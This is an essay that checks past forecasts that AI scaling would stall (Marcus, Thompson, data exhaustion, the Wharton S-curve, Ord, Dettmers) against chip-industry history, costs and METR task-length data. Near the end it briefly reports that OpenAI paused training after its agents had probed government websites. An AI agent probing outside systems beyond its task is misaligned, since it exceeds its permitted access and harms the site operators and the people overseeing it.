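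A jump in demand postpones the ceiling. In the example, if revenue doubles once and stays at the new level, the share being spent halves and the ceiling arrives about 13 years later. A jump of this size may be happening now. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which compiles the industry's sales, expects them to rise from $796 billion in 2025 to $1,803 billion in 2026 and $2,599 billion in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026). If spending stayed on its old path, the 2026 rise alone would delay the ceiling by about 14 years.

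That is too generous. Nearly four-fifths of the 2026 increase comes from memory chips, partly because their prices rose, and those prices can fall again. Sales of logic chips, which pay for nodes such as N2, are expected to grow from about $300 billion to $464 billion, which would add about seven years. Spending also rises faster when demand jumps, as TSMC's higher budget shows.

If sales fell back to their earlier trend, the ceiling would return to its original date, and companies would have expensive new factories to pay off. UDN's *全球半導體市場規模 明年衝2.59兆美元！WSTS大幅上修預測* (2026), relaying a Nikkei report, says demand for AI chips could fall if rules on data centres in the United States become stricter or if Nvidia's customers have trouble financing their purchases. Wei said TSMC had sent a team to the United States to check how far the cloud companies had got with building their data centres and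 securing power for them.

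## The argument applied to limits on AI scaling

People have claimed since at least 2020 that AI scaling is near a limit. Five of these claims are specific or famous enough to score as we scored the chip forecasts. Some of the outcomes are very recent, and parts of the claims are still unresolved.

### Marcus's "hitting a wall"

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), gave the debate its slogan with his 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The essay is more cautious than its title, saying that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps approaching diminishing returns, without giving a date or threshold. His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had begun to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He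 argued that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them, and that developers would probably have to add the explicit symbols and rules that ordinary software uses.

Marcus also used Moore's law, but to argue against the optimists. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular patterns in how language models improve with size and data. Marcus called them mere observations that might not hold forever, like Moore's law, which had arguably begun to slow a decade earlier. Flamm's dates for the two-year cycle roughly support him.

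Marcus has since described his claim differently. *Satya Nadella and the three stages of scientific truth* (Marcus, November 2024) called it a conjecture that deep learning "at least as we knew it" would hit a wall and that new approaches would be needed sooner or later. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the original essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. That essay's title was wrong that a wall had arrived in 2022, since models improved enormously in the following four years. The 2024 version can hardly be proven wrong, because "sooner or later" has no deadline, and the version about AGI is still open.

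The same essay recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would, within five years, read scans better than they did. Marcus wrote that no radiologist had been replaced by 2022. Replacing radiologists is a slightly different test from reading scans better than they do, but Marcus also reported a consensus that the problem was harder than it looked.

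### The cost of computing power

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, made a more measurable claim. Neil Thompson is also an author of the paper on the chip industry's cycle of investment and sales. He and his colleagues collected 1,058 research papers and compared how well AI systems performed with how much computing power their developers had used to train them. In their main model, the computation needed grows as a power of performance:

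computation ∝ (1 / error rate)^α

Theory suggested that α should be at least 4. For ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition in photographs, the estimate based on the hardware developers used was about 14. The best error rate was then 11.5%. With that value of α, cutting it to 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computing power and cost around $100 billion. An exponential formula fitted the data about as well but gave a cost of $10 billion billion, so the cost estimate depended far more on the choice of curve than on the data.

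Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that progress "along current lines" would soon become unaffordable, and that researchers would have to find much more efficient methods. They also called the cost of improvement unsustainable in a magazine version, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

The 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* estimated that reaching the same 5% error rate would cost $1 billion, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The best error rate had fallen to 9% and the estimate of α to 10.8, so reaching 5% would take 567 times the computing power used to reach 9%. By the formula, the lower error rate and the lower α each cut the requirement by a factor of about 14.

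The claim was partly right, since researchers found more efficient methods and training became much more expensive. The revision estimates that three years of better algorithms were worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. But the 2020 paper treated $100 billion as prohibitive, and large technology companies now spend several times that every year on data centres and chips, although not for image recognition. Thompson and colleagues underestimated how much buyers would pay, as Moore did when he worried about the price of chip equipment.

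### Running out of text

Language models learn mostly from text people have written, and the supply of that text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first forecast that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. A later revision instead forecast that they would use up all suitable public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

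The revised calculation uses tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as its unit of text. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and the usable stock was equivalent to about 400 trillion, or 40 times as much. Training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they would match the usable stock in a little over four years.

The date moved partly because engineers had changed what they counted as usable text. Experiments had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than books and other curated sources, and that developers could usefully train on the same text several times. This resembles the "cleverness" that lasted longer than Moore estimated in 1975.

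Villalobos and colleagues' revision counts against the first forecast, although outsiders can't check that forecast properly because developers rarely publish what they train on. The second forecast remains open until 2032. Both are about an input to AI, not its abilities. Villalobos and colleagues thought that AI-generated text, other kinds of data and more efficient learning might keep progress going after the public text ran out. They also cited Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

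### Weaker returns from larger training runs

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later stages adjust it, sometimes by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps, called reasoning, before answering. A reasoning model uses more computing power both in training and for each question.

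In late 2024, reports spread that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller improvements than before. In Marcus's account, executives and investors, including Marc Andreessen and Alexandr Wang, began talking of diminishing returns or "hitting a wall". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that scaling laws, like Moore's law, were empirical observations and not physical laws, and he thought some scepticism would motivate innovation. Amodei said the same week that he had seen nothing to suggest a slowdown.

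These reports are hard to verify because the companies held the evidence, and outsiders could see only the finished models, which combine several kinds of training. But many people concluded from the reports that AI progress was about to slow, and that forecast was wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models.

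### The Wharton curve

The most precise claim concerns the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a research nonprofit, times software engineers on a set of programming tasks, then runs each AI model on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give GPT-4's horizon as about four minutes. METR originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

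In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-shaped curve explained METR's data at least as plausibly as an exponential one. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date, and METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-5's horizon as 214 minutes. If the curve passed near GPT-5, it would level off below about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the Wharton preprint, reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR then estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The comparison is rough because the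 fit used an earlier version of METR's task set, but the gap is too large for the change in tasks to explain.

Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart in which the next model released after the analysis sits well above the curve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* says OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked the preprint by releasing new models on the day it appeared. These are fair criticisms of the single curve, but critics usually leave out the more elaborate model that Ge and colleagues also proposed.

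In that model, a horizon is the product of the base model's ability before it learns to reason and the gain from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-shaped curve. They estimated that the base model's curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, the same month as Nadella's remarks, and that the reasoning curve would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The match with Nadella's date is suggestive but weak evidence, because they assumed that each curve has an inflection point and used the data only to estimate its date.

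The two-part model stayed close to METR's extrapolation until about July 2026 and predicted a plateau afterwards. Nobody can check the plateau yet, because METR's chart ends with Mythos in May 2026. The earlier part of the forecast was too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes gives about eight hours in late March 2026, around when METR tested Mythos. Mythos reached at least twice that.

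Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of several S-shaped curves, spaced out in time, looks exponential at first, grows more slowly as each component levels off, and flattens once the last one has leveled off. This resembles Alexander's account of the airspeed record. Whether AI progress slows therefore depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives, a question Ge and colleagues leave to experts in the field.

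The Wharton team's curve fits the data well partly because of how the team measured the fit. The single curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the Wharton team fitted the horizon itself, which gives long horizons far more weight. A 20% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 1,600 times as much squared error as a 20% error on a 4-minute one. The team acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair and that it tested every curve on the data used to fit it. A version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has the bolder subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its abstract still says the aim is to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

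Nguyen and Fithian have since re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart probably overstates the progress of 2023 and 2024 relative to later progress, which is the opposite of what one would expect if real progress had begun to flatten in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

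| Claim | What would stop or slow, and when | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Affordable progress on current lines, "soon" | Partly right | Efficiency improved as they said it must, but companies also paid far more than they expected |
| Nautilus essay by Marcus, 2022 | Gains from scaling, perhaps already | Unscorable | No date or threshold, and the bolder title was wrong |
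| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | New high-quality text, before 2026 | Probably wrong | They later moved the date to 2026–2032 and widened what counts as usable |
| Executives and press reports, late 2024 | Returns from larger pre-training runs, already | Partly right | Developers turned to other methods, but overall progress sped up |
| Ge and colleagues, single curve, 2026 | Growth in task length, from June 2025 | Wrong | New models far exceeded the curve's ceiling within months |
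| Ge and colleagues, two-part model, 2026 | Growth in task length, from about July 2026 | Open | Too low before July, and METR has published no later measurements |

### Whether reasoning got past the wall

After clock speeds stalled, people whose work could be divided among several cores kept gaining, while others gained much less. The computing power used in pre-training is AI's nearest equivalent to clock speed, because it contributes to performance but isn't what customers want in itself. If reasoning is AI's equivalent of extra cores, we would expect some users to have gained much less from it than others.

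METR's data show that gains on programming tasks continued by the same measure. In this respect AI did better than processors, whose speed on a single task improved more slowly after 2004. But reasoning costs more per answer, so someone with a fixed budget has gained less than scores on benchmark tests suggest.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the rise in AI test scores came from spending more to run the models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. Higher spending explained much less of the progress on AIME, a mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved models on the latter two tests without directly making each answer more expensive.

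The events of late 2024 resemble the switch from nMOS to CMOS circuits more than they resemble the cancellations of 2004, because a replacement was ready. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, two months before Nadella's remarks.

Marcus can count the change of method in his favour, since he had said that larger models would not be enough and new approaches would be needed. But he had proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols, and the laboratories instead applied reinforcement learning to language models, the kind of model he thought was near its limit.

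The laboratories can describe the same change as more scaling. In Amodei's 2024 account, progress depends on network size, training time and data together, so a new way of using computing power fits easily into it. Alexander states this view most clearly in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He says that whenever an old method stopped converting computing power into results efficiently, new methods have let scaling continue. If the present method fails, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then for progress to resume where it stopped.

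At least one side can cite any outcome as support, and both can cite the success of a new method. Alexander's version of the argument has the same weakness as a Moore's law that covers every kind of improvement in chips. His claim that the next method is already waiting would be stronger if he named the method and showed early results, as an engineer could have done for CMOS.

A better test is how much a model improves with each extra unit of computing power. In a 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing power to produce the same gain as giving the model 100 times more when it answers questions. Increases were cheap at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training bill. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase is very expensive.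 In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Ord's estimate depends on early results from one company, and later training methods may be more efficient. But he gives a mechanism, a quantity and an approximate date, which makes his forecast one of the more useful predictions of a limit. METR's measurements up to May 2026 show no sign of the slowdown, but under his forecast it would not have started by then.

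### What progress now costs

Gundlach and colleagues combined published token prices with records of how many tokens each AI model used on a test. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. But the cost of running the newest and best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

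Chips follow a similar pattern, with old performance getting cheaper while the newest factories get more expensive, but the gap grows much faster for AI. At the low end of both ranges, this year's best model costs three times as much to run as last year's best did, while the price of matching last year's score has fallen to a fifth. A buyer therefore pays 15 times as much for the newest model as for last year's level of performance.

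The 5- to 10-fold figure also reflects selection, because it covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the fall in price was smaller by almost a factor of two. The first figure is still the right one for a buyer who always picks the best bargain. The data for software repair cover only 19 models.

AI companies must also build the data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. AI is the main reason for the increase, though not all of the investment is for AI.

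Growth at that rate can't continue for long. American GDP is roughly $31 trillion, so the number of years t until these four companies would be spending all of it satisfies

0.725 × 1.77^t = 31

which gives t ≈ 6.6 years. If GDP grows by 5% a year, the date moves back by only about seven months. Spending would pass 5% of today's GDP in 16 months. The growth rate therefore has to fall a long way within a few years, whatever happens to the technology.

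How much this affects AI's progress depends on how much of that progress comes from spending. It doesn't put a ceiling on AI's abilities or mean that spending must fall. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year from 2010 to 2024, doubling every five or six months. Spending growth of 77% a year would explain only about 35 to 40% of that growth, measured in doublings. The rest would have to come from cheaper computing, longer training runs, and companies devoting a larger share of their machines to a single run. That last source is limited because the share can't exceed 100%.

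Better algorithms would still help if computing power stopped growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons came from better algorithms, with a plausible range of 31 to 71%, and the rest from more computing power. Horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. If the two contributions simply add, algorithms alone would double them about every 285 days, or between 185 and 420 days across the range. That would be much slower than the recent pace, but still much faster than Moore's law.

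The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace with a fixed supply of computers. Thompson and colleagues warned that finding better algorithms may take more computing power, because researchers need it for experiments. If so, progress would slow further.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

The AI trend is young. METR's data begin in 2019, and most of the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used came out after 2022. The yearly doubling of transistor counts had a longer record when it ended in the 1970s. Alexander's Lindy estimate accounts for this, but the sixty years that Moore's law has lasted can't be added to the AI trend's seven.

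AI investment is also growing much faster than chipmaking costs did. It is rising 77% a year, which doubles it in about 15 months, whereas the cost of a given amount of leading-edge chip capacity rose about 11% a year and took between six and seven years to double. Chip companies had decades to find new customers before each factory became unaffordable, but AI companies have only a few years to earn enough to justify what they are building.

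The possibility that software gains will compound favours the optimists. If AI systems can do AI research, each better system could speed up work on the next. Faster computers also help engineers design new chips, but that feedback is weaker. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the AI feedback with a number for how easily progress on some research tasks can make up for slow progress on others. If the number is zero, the slowest task limits overall progress. The paper's baseline value is 0.61, which allows some substitution but leaves the slowest tasks as a serious bottleneck. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of bottleneck in processors.

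In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making AI models run on less hardware, argued that AI scaling faces a physical limit. He wrote that graphics chips had stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, apart from one-off gains such as shorter number formats and faster memory. He argued that those gains were running out, while steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources. He expected scaling to have perhaps one or two years left.

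Dan Fu, another specialist in efficient AI systems, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He argued that developers were using only a small part of what existing chips could do, and that companies were already installing newer hardware and larger clusters than those used to train the models then available. He concluded that models would keep improving for some time even if chips did not.

Dettmers and Fu can both be right, because spare capacity delays a limit without removing it. Dettmers's point about number formats agrees with The Chip Letter's view that such gains may not repeat, and his argument has the same form as Moore's in 1975. Fu in effect argues that Dettmers has underestimated the remaining waste, as Moore did. Fu's argument would be stronger with an estimate of when the spare capacity runs out. Dettmers has set himself a deadline of about the end of 2027.

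Many forecasters have been too cautious about AI so far. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that in 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the first general AI system in 2062. In the site's July 2026 list of questions, the median was October 2032. This change shows that forecasters revised their views, but not which date was better, because no such system has settled the question. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The Foundation for American Innovation calls this general error "exponential blindness".

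This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a slowdown that are based only on how fast progress has been. It is weaker evidence against Ord or Dettmers, who argue from costs and hardware. Experts have also been too optimistic, as Hinton was about radiology and forecasters of nuclear power costs were for decades.

### Slowing down on purpose

An AI trend can also end because developers decide to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian note that the prospect of slowing AI development became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026, and that METR's chart had already helped motivate campaigners for a slowdown. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after its agents had probed government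 websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the same report.

Pauses like these make forecasts of a limit harder to judge. If task lengths level off in 2027, the two-part Wharton model, Ord and Dettmers will all appear to have been right, even if a safety decision or a new law caused the leveling off.

To tell the cases apart, we would need to know whether larger training runs were bringing smaller gains before developers stopped them, and the companies hold most of that evidence. METR may not be able to supply it from outside. It considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so without longer tasks, a plateau on its chart could mean either that AI had leveled off or that the test had reached its limit.
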